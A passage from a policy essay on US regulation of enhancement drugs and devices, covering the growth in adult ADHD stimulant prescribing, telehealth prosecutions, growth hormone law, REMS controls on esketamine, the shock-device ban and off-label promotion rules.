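| Female, all ages | 21.6 | 31.4 | 41.4 | +32% |
| Male, all ages | 28.9 | 36.0 | 39.3 | +9% |

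People aged 20 and under received 54 per cent of stimulant prescriptions in 2012 but 32 per cent in 2023. Almost all the growth in prescriptions was among adults, and since 2022 women and girls have received more prescriptions than men and boys.

The growth began before the pandemic and then accelerated. Danielson, Bohm and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in Stimulant Prescription Fills Among Commercially Insured Children and Adults*, measured the share of people with health insurance through an employer who filled at least one stimulant prescription in a year. Among women aged 35 to 39, the share rose from 3.1 per cent in 2016 to 4.0 per cent in 2020, and then to 4.7 per cent in 2021. Among women aged 20 to 24, it had been falling slowly but rose from 5.2 to 6.2 per cent in 2021. Boys aged 10 to 14 still had the highest share of any group, at 9.9 per cent, though it was falling.

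Growth slowed in 2023, when prescriptions rose by only 1.4 per cent during a national shortage of the drugs. Newer figures cover only people with commercial insurance. Axios' *ADHD medication surges for young women* (2026) reports an analysis by Trilliant Health, a data company, which found that prescriptions rose by 94 per cent for women aged 18 to 44 between 2018 and 2024, and by 65 per cent for men of the same age. Primary care providers wrote the most prescriptions in 2018, but by 2024 a group made up mostly of nurse practitioners and physician assistants had overtaken them, writing 34 per cent.

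Estimates from insurance records disagree on how many of these patients have an ADHD diagnosis. Trilliant Health found a diagnosis within the previous year for 86.4 per cent of stimulant patients in 2018 and 57.0 per cent in 2023. Danielson and colleagues found signs of ADHD care for between 53 and 77 per cent of adult users, depending on age, with little change from 2016 to 2021. However, they defined ADHD care partly by filled prescriptions for ADHD drugs, which makes the test somewhat circular. In IQVIA's data, 39 per cent of new prescriptions followed an ADHD diagnosis in the past year, and that share rose slightly between 2019 and 2023.

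A missing diagnosis doesn't prove that a prescription was off-label. When a patient pays cash for an appointment, there is no insurance claim to record the diagnosis, but the pharmacy still records the prescription. The drop in Trilliant's figures could therefore mean that clinicians are prescribing more often without a diagnosis or that more people are being diagnosed outside the insurance system, and these data can't show which.

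### What a questionnaire can and cannot establish

Many adult assessments start with a short questionnaire about symptoms. An illustrative calculation, with invented but plausible figures, shows why they shouldn't end there. Suppose that 4 per cent of adults have ADHD. The questionnaire has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of people who have the disorder, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it correctly clears 90 per cent of those who don't. Among 10,000 adults:

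- with ADHD: 400 people, of whom the questionnaire flags 400 × 0.90 = 360
- without ADHD: 9,600 people, of whom it flags 9,600 × 0.10 = 960
- share of flagged people who have ADHD: 360 ÷ (360 + 960) = 27 per cent

The test is right nine times out of ten, but nearly three in four of the people it flags don't have ADHD. People without the disorder outnumber those with it by 24 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces more false positives than there are people with ADHD.

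A full assessment adds information that the questionnaire lacks. The clinician asks when the difficulties started, looks for school reports or talks to a relative, and checks whether the difficulties have damaged the person's work or relationships. The clinician also considers anxiety, depression, poor sleep and drug use, any of which can impair concentration. If the clinician is also right about 90 per cent of people in each group, and the errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's, the assessment confirms 324 of the 360 true cases and wrongly confirms 96 of the 960 false ones, so 77 per cent of those diagnosed now have ADHD.

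The result also depends on who comes for an assessment. People who see a psychiatrist after struggling for years are more likely to have ADHD than people chosen at random. If 40 per cent of them have it, 86 per cent of those flagged by the same questionnaire are true cases. If a company's advertising urges everyone who loses their keys to take an online quiz, the people it tests will be more like the general population, and a larger share of the cases it identifies will be false, even if its clinicians are as careful as anyone else's.

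All these figures depend on honest answers. For *Detection of Feigned ADHD in College Students*, Sollman, Ranseen and Berry (2010) asked some students to read briefly about ADHD and then fake it. Symptom checklists did little to distinguish them from students who really had the disorder. A questionnaire alone can't stop a healthy person who wants the drug and knows which answers to give.

### Cerebral and Done

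In March 2020, as the pandemic closed clinics, the DEA let clinicians prescribe controlled drugs to patients they had met only by video. Two start-ups, Cerebral and Done, built large businesses on this change. Both sold monthly subscriptions, advertised heavily on social media and connected customers with clinicians, many of them nurse practitioners.

Cerebral treated several conditions, and ADHD became an important part of its business. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn concluded that the company had encouraged stimulant prescribing partly to keep subscribers paying. Cerebral stopped prescribing controlled drugs in 2022 while under investigation. In November 2024 it agreed to pay more than $3.6 million, and the prosecutors agreed not to charge it.

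The telehealth company Done concentrated on ADHD. It paid clinicians by the refill, not by the visit, according to Newsome's *ADHD Undone*, an account for psychiatric clinicians. Prosecutors said that the company kept first appointments under 30 minutes, told clinicians to prescribe stimulants even to customers who didn't qualify, and offered subscribers automatic monthly refill requests. In 2025 a jury convicted the founder, Ruthia He, and the clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs illegally, to commit health care fraud, and to deceive pharmacies and insurers into filling medically unnecessary prescriptions (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Telehealth CEO Gets Six Years In Prison*). In July 2026 a judge fined He and Brody $1 million each and sentenced He to six years in prison.

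Pennic (2026), in *Done Global Executives Sentenced to Prison in $90M Online Adderall Fraud Case*, puts the number of pills at 37 million. The title of Law360's *2 Ex-Telehealth Execs Sentenced For $100M Adderall Scheme* gives a higher dollar figure than Pennic's. Some of Done's customers certainly had ADHD. The verdict established what the two executives had conspired to do, but not how many customers had the condition.

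*The Rise in Stimulant Prescribing* (Laughery, 2026), a presentation by a senior DEA official, describes a pattern the agency sees at online intermediaries. They don't accept insurance, and they charge by subscription, which discourages follow-up visits within the month. They offer a single service that always leads to the same type of controlled drug, and more than 90 per cent of what they prescribe is controlled. Most of their clinicians are nurse practitioners without a psychiatric specialism. The slides give no data behind these observations, but the companies have a clear incentive to diagnose ADHD, since they lose a customer if a subscriber leaves after being correctly told that she doesn't have it.

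Telehealth's share of the national growth is harder to determine. IQVIA linked about 0.3 per cent of new stimulant prescriptions to a remote visit before March 2020, more than 10 per cent in April 2020, and just under 6 per cent through 2023. It identified those visits from insurance claims, so it would tend to miss companies that refuse insurance. Even so, Done can't account for much of the rise. At 30 pills each, Done's 37 million pills amount to about 1.2 million prescriptions over several years, while American pharmacies filled 80.8 million stimulant prescriptions in 2023.

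CIDRAP's *Stimulant prescribing for adults doubled over COVID pandemic, analysis suggests* reports that new stimulant prescriptions for adults also doubled in Ontario, Canada, where American prescribing rules don't apply.

### The new rule on remote prescribing

Congress had tried to stop careless online prescribing years earlier. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 is named after an 18-year-old who died after taking Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. A doctor who had never examined him had prescribed it through an online pharmacy. The Act generally requires clinicians to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. It allows exceptions, including a special registration for telemedicine, but the DEA did not create that registration for 18 years. Instead, it extended the pandemic exception four times (DEA, 2026).

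The permanent rule, the DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates two registrations for clinicians who want to prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never examined in person. The basic registration covers less tightly controlled drugs, such as many sleeping pills. Stimulants require the advanced registration. Kuntz (2026) reports in *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* that it is open to seven specialties, including psychiatry, paediatrics and neurology. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants qualify if they are certified in the specialty or have a formal agreement with a physician who has the registration.

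Clinicians must also hold a DEA registration for each state in which they treat patients remotely, which costs $55 per state. Before prescribing, they must check state databases of patients' other controlled prescriptions, which can reveal whether a patient is collecting pills from several clinicians. The temporary pandemic authority still applies through 15 August 2027, and clinicians who apply by that date may keep prescribing by video while they wait for a decision.

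The DEA dropped several stricter ideas from its 2025 proposal. One would have limited remote prescriptions to half of a clinician's Schedule II prescribing. Another would have required the clinician and patient to be in the same state for Schedule II prescriptions. The agency also dropped, for now, a separate registration for telehealth platforms. This could matter because Done's executives designed the system in which its clinicians worked. Prosecutors can still charge such executives, as they did at Done, but only after patients have received the pills.

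The specialty requirement should exclude some of the least qualified prescribers. It doesn't test whether a diagnosis is right, and neither did the old requirement to meet in person, since a hurried doctor can accept a patient's story in an office as easily as over video.

### Pills from friends

Most people who misuse ADHD drugs get them from friends or relatives, according to *ADHD medication misuse declines among U.S. adults, study finds* (Abrams, 2026), a University of Southern California article about an FDA-commissioned review of 64 studies. Misuse here means taking the drugs without a prescription or differently from how a clinician directed. About 35 per cent of people who misuse them do it to concentrate and about 31 per cent to stay alert, while about 16 per cent want to get high or counter the effects of another drug. The typical young user swallows an occasional pill, often Adderall,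 to get through detailed work. A smaller group, mostly over 30, takes the drugs on seven or more days a month and is more likely to snort or inject them.

In 2023 about 3.7 per cent of adults under 30 had misused prescription stimulants, down from 7.5 per cent in 2016. The shortage that began in 2022 may explain part of the fall. Campus surveys give higher figures, and epocrates' *ADHD stimulant misuse drops sharply, but some heavy users remain* (2026) reports a range of 8 to 20 per cent from the same review.

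These rates are less reliable than they look, partly because they depend on people admitting to something illegal. Campus studies often include only the students willing to answer, and some cover the past year while others cover a lifetime. Totals for "misuse" also overstate use for enhancement, because they include patients who take an extra pill and people who mix one with alcohol at a party.

Relying on a diagnosis also makes surveys understate how many healthy people take stimulants. In the national school survey, pupils report whether they have taken the drugs "without a doctor telling you to take them" (quoted in Psychiatric News, 2025). A healthy student who obtained a prescription by exaggerating symptoms can truthfully answer no. If diagnoses become easier to get, some people who used to borrow pills will have their own, and measured misuse will fall even though just as many healthy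 people take the drugs. This could explain why, as HealthDay (2025) reports, American teenagers' current medical use rose between 2005 and 2023 while their non-medical use fell. But the same trends could also mean that teenagers with real ADHD got proper treatment and had less need to borrow pills.

Prescribing and sharing seem to be connected. A study of 231,141 American secondary students, cited in *Non‐Medical Use of Prescription Stimulants in Australia*, found that the odds of non-medical use were 36 per cent higher in schools with the most stimulant prescribing than in schools with none. Schools differ in many other ways, so the extra prescriptions may not be the whole cause, but they do put pills within reach of people no clinician has assessed.

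Patients with a prescription are also at risk. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a national survey in which 25.3 per cent of adults who used prescription stimulants misused them, and 9.0 per cent had a stimulant use disorder, meaning that they had trouble controlling their use or were harmed by it. Of those with the disorder, 72.9 per cent had used only their own prescribed pills. Misuse was about three times as common with amphetamines as with methylphenidate.

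### Whether the drugs help healthy people

Laboratory evidence suggests that stimulants slightly improve healthy people's performance on some tests, so when diagnosis fails to limit their use, the result may not be entirely harmful. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of single doses in healthy people who had slept normally. Methylphenidate improved performance overall by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. That is enough to lift an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Its effect was larger on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil had an overall effect of 0.12, and dextroamphetamine, a main ingredient of Adderall, had no detectable effect.

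Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, replaced the usual narrow tests with a harder task, the knapsack problem. Participants are given items with different weights and values and must choose the most valuable combination that stays under a weight limit. No simple method always works, so they must search and plan. Forty healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 did the task on four days, after taking 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which had been taken.

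On the drugs, people tried harder and did slightly worse. How often they found the best solution did not differ significantly between conditions (about half the time in each), but the average value of their knapsacks fell. On methylphenidate they spent about 50 per cent longer on each problem than on the placebo. They moved more items in and out, and each move achieved less. People who had been above average on the placebo tended to drop below average on methylphenidate, while weaker performers tended to improve. Chance alone would produce some of that reversal, because a person who scores unusually well one day will usually score closer to average the next.

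A study of forty people taking single fixed doses isn't conclusive, and its results conflict with earlier evidence on modafinil and complex tasks. Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, reviewed 24 studies and found that benefits appeared more consistently in longer, more complex tests than in simple ones. The results probably depend on the kind of complexity. Extra persistence helps with a long, dull task, but it can hurt when the person needs to stop and think of a better approach.

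Brain imaging published in 2025 supports the idea that the drugs act mainly on drive. Kay and colleagues, in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, analysed scans of 5,795 children aged 8 to 11. Those who had taken a stimulant that day differed from the others mainly in brain regions involved in wakefulness and reward, not in the networks usually associated with attention. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they gave methylphenidate to five healthy adults. Stimulants also seemed to reverse signs of too little sleep in the brain. Children with ADHD and children who slept badly did better at school and on tests if they took stimulants, but well-rested children without ADHD did not. The study didn't assign children to treatment at random, so their families or symptoms may explain part of the difference.

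Lack of sleep could explain why students are enthusiastic about stimulants even though Roberts and colleagues found only small effects. Those trials tested rested people, but a student with an exam in the morning may have been awake all night, when a drug that restores alertness helps much more. Stimulants may also distort users' judgement of how well the drugs work. In *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts in healthy people*, Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2013) gave 46 healthy young adults Adderall's ingredients and a placebo on different days. The drug did little for their scores on a range of tests, but they believed that they had done better on the drug.

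The harms are poorly understood. Abrams reports that the review commissioned by the FDA found no long-term American studies of the health effects of misusing ADHD stimulants. An authority weighing the gains and losses for healthy users would have a rough estimate of the gain from one dose but almost no evidence on the effects of years of use.

### Too few diagnoses or too many

The growth in adult prescribing may be a correction for past underdiagnosis. For decades psychiatrists thought of ADHD as a disorder of boys who couldn't sit still, and overlooked girls whose main symptom was inattention. Many children with ADHD still have symptoms as adults. On this view, women in their thirties are now receiving a diagnosis that boys of their generation received in childhood. Sahakian and Langley (2026), in *Global data shows a sharp rise in adult ADHD diagnoses*, attribute the worldwide increase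 to better recognition of people whom clinicians used to miss. The age and sex pattern in the American figures fits this explanation, since growth has been strongest in the groups that were most overlooked.

A federal survey adds some support. Staley and colleagues (2024), of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimated that 15.5 million American adults, or 6 per cent, had a current ADHD diagnosis in late 2023, and that about half had received it as adults. Only about a third of those diagnosed had taken a stimulant in the past year. If people sought the diagnosis only to get pills, a larger share would presumably have taken them.

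The same pattern would appear if the diagnosis had become a formality. Adults in their twenties, thirties and forties have demanding jobs, spend long days at a screen and see social media posts that call distraction a symptom. Six per cent is also higher than the roughly 4 per cent estimated in an influential national survey in the early 2000s, although psychiatrists have since widened the criteria. The United States has well-established guidelines for diagnosing ADHD in children but not in adults, so a twenty-minute assessment violates no agreed national standard. Generalists are making more of these diagnoses, although Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Axios that the diagnosis is difficult for non-specialists, especially when nobody assessed the patient in childhood.

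Olfson thinks it likely that many people who need stimulants aren't getting them while others take them without needing them. A woman without a psychiatrist nearby may go untreated in the same month that a healthy man gets a prescription by passing an online quiz. National prescription totals don't show how common each error is, because one missed patient and one mistaken prescription produce the same total as two correct decisions. To measure both errors, researchers would have to fully assess a random sample of adults, including some with new prescriptions, without knowing who had already received a diagnosis.

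Until that proportion is known, it will be hard to say how much harm stricter diagnosis would do. A longer assessment with a specialist would turn away more healthy people, but specialists are scarce, and Danielson and colleagues count poor access to trained clinicians among the reasons adult ADHD care is a public health concern. People with severe ADHD may also find it harder than most to keep several appointments and find old school records. A clear adult guideline would be a less burdensome first step, because it would give careful prescribers something to follow and prosecutors a standard for judging careless ones.

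## Restricting use by law: growth hormone, controlled distribution and device bans

A diagnosis requirement lets the clinician decide who gets a drug. Congress limited that discretion for human growth hormone by making it a crime to supply the hormone for a use the FDA has not approved, even if a doctor has prescribed it.

### Growth hormone after 1985

The pituitary gland makes growth hormone, which children need to reach a normal height. Until 1985 the medical supply came from the pituitary glands of corpses, and it was so scarce that doctors reserved it for children who made almost none of their own. That spring, distribution in the United States stopped because several recipients had died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. In October the FDA approved Protropin, a synthetic version from the biotechnology company Genentech, for children with growth hormone deficiency. Protropin couldn't transmit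 the disease, and Genentech could make as much as people would buy.

Healthy people soon wanted growth hormone too. Bodybuilders and athletes took it to add muscle, and sports authorities had no working test for it until 2004. Parents requested it for short children who had no hormone deficiency. In 1990 Daniel Rudman and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that twelve men over 60 had gained lean tissue and lost fat after six months of injections, and clinics began to sell the hormone as a remedy for ageing.

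*Sentencing of Food and Drug Offenses*, an FDA medical officer's testimony (Perlstein, 2008), cites a later Stanford review of 31 studies in healthy older people. The hormone slightly improved body composition, but side effects such as swelling, joint pain and raised blood sugar were unacceptably common. Bodybuilders typically inject 16 to 41 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, while an adult with severe deficiency needs about 5 to 10.

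### Whom section 333(e) reaches

Congress wrote section 333(e) of title 21 of the U.S. Code in 1988 for anabolic steroids. In 1990 it made steroids controlled drugs and replaced them in the section with growth hormone. Anyone who "knowingly distributes, or possesses with intent to distribute" the hormone for an unlawful human use commits a felony. A use is lawful only if it treats a disease or other recognised medical condition, the FDA has authorised it, and a physician has ordered it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offence involves a person under 18.

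The provision covers a dealer who sells vials at a gym, a clinic that sells them to a healthy 50-year-old, and a pharmacist who knowingly supplies that clinic. It doesn't cover the customer, unless the customer intends to pass some on. It is less clear whether it covers a doctor who only writes the prescription. Issues in Science and Technology describes it as a felony to "prescribe" the hormone for an unapproved purpose, but the statute uses the word "distributes". A doctor who sells vials from the office clearly distributes them. If a doctor leaves the sale to a pharmacy, prosecutors could charge the doctor with conspiracy or with aiding the offence, but they would have to prove more than that the doctor wrote the prescription.

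Congress avoided defining enhancement by using growth hormone's approved label as the legal boundary, so the law also restricts doctors who want to treat sick patients. A specialist may try almost any other drug for an unapproved use in a rare disease, but supplying growth hormone that way is as illegal as supplying it to a bodybuilder.

The law is less intrusive than a full ban on enhancement would be because it does not target users. Issues in Science and Technology argues that a full ban would have to punish use as well as sale, because muscle remains after the drug is gone. It compares such a ban to the rules in elite sport, where athletes must report their whereabouts and submit to unannounced tests.

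### How often prosecutors have used it

The threat of prison did not stop clinics from advertising. In a submission titled *Sentencing of human growth hormone offenses*, Perls (2008) counted websites of 279 anti-ageing clinics offering the hormone and 26 pharmacies supplying it. Perls, a Boston University geriatrician, had reviewed seized clinic records for the DEA. The typical new patient in those records was a healthy man between his late twenties and mid-forties who lifted weights almost daily.

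Clinics protected themselves by diagnosing patients with growth hormone deficiency, for which adults can lawfully receive the hormone. True deficiency affects about one adult in 10,000. To diagnose it, a doctor needs evidence of pituitary disease or injury, or of a deficiency in childhood. The patient must also fail a stimulation test, meaning that a drug that should trigger a release of the hormone does not. One Arizona doctor recorded a "low level deficiency" for nearly every patient, but none of the 19 files Perls reviewed contained such evidence. The patients paid cash, typically $3,000 to $4,000 every three months for growth hormone alone. Of the five brands approved for deficiency, four had labels stating that patients must have the test. The label for the fifth, Saizen, used "should", and Perls found clinics treating that word as permission to skip the test.

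Some sellers may have been unsure of the law. Seventeen years after Congress passed the law, Coastal Courier's *Confusion reigns over US rules on growth hormone* reported that doctors, pharmacists and law enforcement agents disagreed about what it meant, and described the threat of prison as "rarely enforced".

The FDA did investigate illicit growth hormone. McConagha (2008), an FDA assistant commissioner, testified in *Sentencing of Food and Drug Offenses* that by 2008 the agency's forensic laboratory had data on it from more than 275 criminal investigations. But McConagha called enforcement "extremely difficult" because federal judges had no sentencing guideline for the offence. Judges borrowed guidelines for fraud, drug dealing or food and drug violations, so similar sellers could receive very different sentences and prosecutors hesitated to bring cases. Twenty years after the law, the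 U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010) still had no guideline for the offence.

Some prosecutions followed. The DEA's *Four Defendants Charged* (2014) describes a charge of conspiracy to distribute growth hormone in the case of Biogenesis, a group of Miami anti-ageing clinics. In other cases prosecutors have charged different crimes. InsuranceNewsNet's *West Hollywood doctor taken into custody in health care fraud case* reports allegations that a doctor diverted Serostim, a growth hormone approved for HIV patients with severe weight loss, to anti-ageing customers. The doctor was charged with fraud, making false statements and witness tampering.

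No one seems to publish a regular count of convictions under 333(e). TRAC, a research group that compiles federal prosecution records, lists six convictions in part of fiscal year 2026 under all of section 333, which also covers counterfeit drugs, misbranded food and much else. So at most six convictions in that period were for growth hormone.

At least half of one year's growth hormone sales probably went to patients who couldn't legally receive the drug, according to an Associated Press analysis published in MPR News' *Big Pharma cashes in on HGH abuse* (2013). The analysis compared sales with the number of people known to have the approved conditions, so the estimate depends on how many patients go undiagnosed. It also can't show how much more of the hormone would have sold without the law. The high price and daily injections would have limited demand anyway.

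### A wider label: the shortest children

The lawful use of growth hormone also grew, because each new indication the FDA approves becomes lawful under 333(e). By early 2003 the agency had approved the hormone for several conditions in which the body makes enough of it, including Turner syndrome, a chromosomal disorder that leaves girls short.

In July 2003 the FDA approved Eli Lilly's Humatrope for idiopathic short stature, or being very short for no known medical reason. A child qualifies if their height is at least 2.25 standard deviations below the average for their age and sex, and if they are still growing but too slowly to be likely to reach a normal adult height. In adults, that height cut-off corresponds to about 160 cm (5 ft 3 in) for men and 150 cm (4 ft 11 in) for women.

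Heights closely follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, so the share of children below the cut-off is easy to work out:

- at −2.25 standard deviations: 1.22 per cent of children, or about 1 in 82
- at −2, a common medical definition of short stature: 2.28 per cent, or about 1 in 44

The United States had roughly 37 million children aged 7 to 15 at the time, and 1.22 per cent of them is about 450,000. Some of these children would not have qualified because they had a known disease or had nearly stopped growing. Loosening the cut-off by a quarter of a standard deviation would have almost doubled the number.

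Lilly's evidence came from two trials. In the placebo-controlled trial, which Leschek and colleagues published in 2004, 68 children received injections three times a week. Those followed to adult height received them for 4.4 years on average. The treated children ended up 3.7 cm taller than those on placebo, but the researchers could measure adult height in only 33 of the 68. The other trial compared doses and had no untreated group. Children on the highest dose outgrew their predicted height by about 7 cm, and those on the lowest by about 5 cm, though predictions of adult height are imprecise.

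Lee and colleagues (2006), in the Archives of Pediatrics & Adolescent Medicine, estimated the cost of a 1.9-inch (4.8 cm) gain for a ten-year-old boy at $99,959, or about $20,700 per centimetre. An earlier meta-analysis by Finkelstein and colleagues (2002) put the cost at more than $35,000 per inch, or about $14,000 per centimetre.

### Was the approval justified?

Fairness is the best argument for approving growth hormone for short children who aren't deficient in it. If two boys are both on course to reach 160 cm, one because a brain tumour damaged his pituitary and the other because his parents are short, they will face the same teasing and the same trouble reaching high shelves. The tests for deficiency are also unreliable near the threshold, so some children had been missing treatment because of a test result. The FDA had already accepted treatment for children with Turner syndrome,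 who aren't deficient either, and the height gains in Lilly's trials were similar. In June 2003 the FDA's advisers voted 8 to 2 in favour.

Opponents replied that these children weren't ill. Treatment meant years of injections, most of them given at home by parents, for a benefit the child might not have chosen. The trials measured height, and there was little evidence that short children were generally unhappy or that the extra height made them happier. The benefit of height also depends partly on being taller than other people. If treatment lifted every child above the cut-off, other children would become the shortest 1.2 per cent.

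The fairness argument shows that a deficiency is a poor test of who deserves help, but it doesn't justify a cutoff of −2.25 standard deviations, since a child at −2.2 has almost the same complaint. The small size of the gain is a more serious problem. The 3.7 cm gained in the placebo-controlled trial was about half a standard deviation, which would take a child from the 1st percentile to about the 4th. The FDA had reasonable evidence that the drug adds height, but much less evidence that it improves lives. European regulators have not approved this use.

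Lilly promised not to advertise the new use to the public, to market it only to specialists in children's hormones, and to distribute the drug through a limited set of pharmacies. These promises addressed the fear that parents of merely short children would seek the drug next. Four years later, Congress gave the FDA the power to require controls of this kind.

### Controlling the setting: esketamine and ketamine

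Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) when it thinks a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. Some REMS involve little more than information for patients or doctors. Stricter ones can require training for prescribers, certification for pharmacies, a patient register, or treatment only in certain places.

Esketamine, which Johnson & Johnson sells as the nasal spray Spravato, has a strict one. The FDA approved it in 2019 for depression that other drugs had failed to relieve. It can cause sedation and dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings, and people may misuse it. The programme works as follows:

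1. The company supplies the drug only to certified pharmacies and treatment sites.
2. Staff explain the risks, and outpatients enrol in a register.
3. The patient takes the spray at the site while a health worker watches.
4. Staff monitor the patient for at least two hours and report serious reactions.
5. The patient never takes a dose home and may not drive until the next day, after a restful sleep.

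The main legal duties fall on the company. Under the U.S. Code, a company that breaks its REMS can face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation. If it continues after a warning, the penalty doubles every 30 days, up to $10 million in a single proceeding.

Ketamine is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, one of which is esketamine. The FDA approved ketamine as an anaesthetic in 1970, and several companies now sell cheap generic versions. Both are controlled drugs, but ketamine has no REMS. Clinics give it off-label for depression by infusion into a vein, and some telehealth companies have sent patients tablets or lozenges to take at home. In 2023 the FDA warned about the dangers of taking compounded ketamine, which pharmacies mix to order, without a health worker present. A patient who finds esketamine's two-hour wait inconvenient can therefore turn to ketamine, which has fewer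 controls.

There is some reason for ketamine not having a REMS. An anaesthetist already watches the patient throughout an operation, so for the approved use a REMS would add paperwork but little safety. The FDA can impose one on an older drug when new safety information justifies it, but emergency rooms and operating theatres would then have to comply because of what happens in depression clinics.

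A REMS like esketamine's also doesn't control why a patient receives the drug. A certified clinic may give the drug for an unapproved purpose if the clinic follows the same steps. The FDA can't impose a REMS for reasons of fairness, just as it can't refuse approval for those reasons.

### Banning one use of a device

The FDA can ban a device that deceives patients or presents "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury" if changing the labelling can't solve the problem. According to RAPS's *Appeals court overturns FDA’s ban of electric shock*, the agency had done this only twice, for prosthetic hair fibres in 1983 and powdered surgical gloves in 2016, before it banned an electric shock device used at one centre in Massachusetts.

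The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center serves children and adults with developmental disabilities, some of whom bang their heads or bite themselves. For about 50 of them, treatment plans allowed staff to respond to this behaviour with an electric shock through electrodes on the skin. The centre has defended the shocks as a last resort for people whom other treatments have failed. The FDA found risks of burns, tissue damage, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Its *Banned Devices* (2020) prohibited the devices for self-injurious or aggressive behaviour. The ban left the same kind of device legal for other purposes, such as helping people to stop smoking (Walsh and Gibbs, *FDA Medical Device Ban Overturned For the First Time*, 2021).

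The centre sued, and in July 2021 a federal appeals court overturned the ban by two votes to one. According to the Center for Public Representation, a disability rights organisation, the judges did not assess the FDA's evidence. They held that the agency had no power to ban a device for some uses and not others, and that such a ban broke the 1997 rule against interfering with medical practice. On this reading, the FDA could ban a device outright, but doctors could choose how to use any device it left on the market. Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021) reported that the full court refused to rehear the case.

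In December 2022 Congress amended the statute to let the FDA ban a device for one or more intended uses. A device banned for a use no longer counts as legally marketed for that use, so the medical-practice rule doesn't protect that use. The FDA has no such general power over drugs. It can still ban a device only on the grounds of deception or a risk to health.

The FDA proposed the shock-device ban again in March 2024, limited to the same use. Its agenda listed a final rule for May 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026). *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out*, a STAT article of 1 June reposted by JBizNews, reported that the deadline had passed without a decision. The FDA appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, which would leave the devices legal.

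### When limits on use hold

Controls on use are easiest to run when there are few suppliers. One company sells Spravato, so the FDA can hold it responsible for every treatment site. Growth hormone had eight approved manufacturers by 2008, still a manageable number, but Perlstein reported that most bodybuilders who used it bought it from illicit sources without a valid prescription. A REMS on ketamine would have to apply to every generic manufacturer, and compounding pharmacies could still provide a way around it.

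The authority must also be able to trace the product to the person who takes it. Staff watch the patient use each dose of Spravato. Growth hormone leaves the pharmacy as a powder in a vial, and a supply that looks lawful on paper can end up with someone else, as in the alleged Serostim scheme. According to McConagha, the FDA's laboratory needed at least three hours of work per sample just to confirm that a seized powder contained the hormone.

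Limits on who may receive a product, or where, are also easier to enforce than limits on why, because an inspector can more easily check whether they have been followed. Anyone with a growth chart can check whether a child's height is more than 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, and an inspector can check whether a clinic keeps patients for two hours. A diagnosis of growth hormone deficiency in an adult is harder to check, because it depends on a test that a clinic can skip and a judgement it can invent. Purposes such as "anti-ageing" are harder still, since the same injection may go to a patient with a real deficiency and to one who mainly wants to look younger.

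Meeting these practical conditions is not enough if the government doesn't act. The shock devices meet them unusually well, since only one centre uses the devices, on about 50 people, and nobody disputes what they are used for. An FDA advisory panel recommended a ban in 2014, but twelve years later the agency was still considering public comments. Botulinum toxin has thousands of suppliers and millions of satisfied customers, so a ban on its cosmetic use would meet far more opposition.

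## Restricting what sellers may say: modafinil and the weight-loss drugs

American doctors may prescribe most drugs for any purpose, but a drug company may not promote its product for a purpose the FDA has not approved. A regulator can check promotion more easily than it can check why each patient wants a drug, as long as the company that holds the approval also does the selling.

### Where the rule comes from

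The Act does not state this rule outright. The judges in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Caronia* (2012), an appeal by a convicted sales representative, pointed out that neither the statute nor the FDA's regulations expressly prohibit promoting a drug for off-label use. Prosecutors derive the offence from the rules on labelling:

1. It is a crime to ship a misbranded drug across state lines.
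2. A drug is misbranded if its labelling lacks "adequate directions for use".
3. FDA regulations define these as directions that let a layperson use the drug safely for the purposes for which it is intended.
4. Those purposes depend on the objective intent of the people responsible for the labelling, and what their sales staff say is evidence of that intent.
5. If a representative recommends a narcolepsy drug for tiredness, tiredness becomes an intended use. The labelling has no directions for it, and the company can't add any until the FDA approves that use. The drug is therefore misbranded.

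Whether anyone has committed the crime depends only on what the company said about the tablets, because the tablets and the leaflet are the same either way. An individual can go to prison for up to a year, or up to three years for a repeat offence or one meant to defraud or mislead. A company can be fined $200,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offence, whichever is greater.

The rule against advertising unapproved uses exists mainly to protect the approval system. If a company could advertise a drug for every use after proving that it works for one, it would probably test the drug on whichever disease was easiest to study.

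### Modafinil outgrows narcolepsy

Narcolepsy, which causes overwhelming daytime sleepiness, affects between two and five people in 10,000. *Making modafinil* (Scholte and Yaqub, 2025) describes how the French company that created modafinil hesitated to develop it because so few people had the disease. The American company Cephalon bought the US rights in 1993, and in December 1998 the FDA approved the drug for narcolepsy under the name Provigil.

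The FDA had some warning that other people would want modafinil. During the review, one of its scientists, Michael Klein, argued that the drug had considerable potential for abuse and needed tighter controls. A consultant for Cephalon replied that taking it for ADHD, or to stay awake and perform better, would be "not abuse, but misuse". Cephalon largely won the argument, and modafinil went into Schedule IV, for drugs with a low potential for abuse. So Cephalon and the FDA had discussed enhancement before approval, but only as part of a dispute about addiction.

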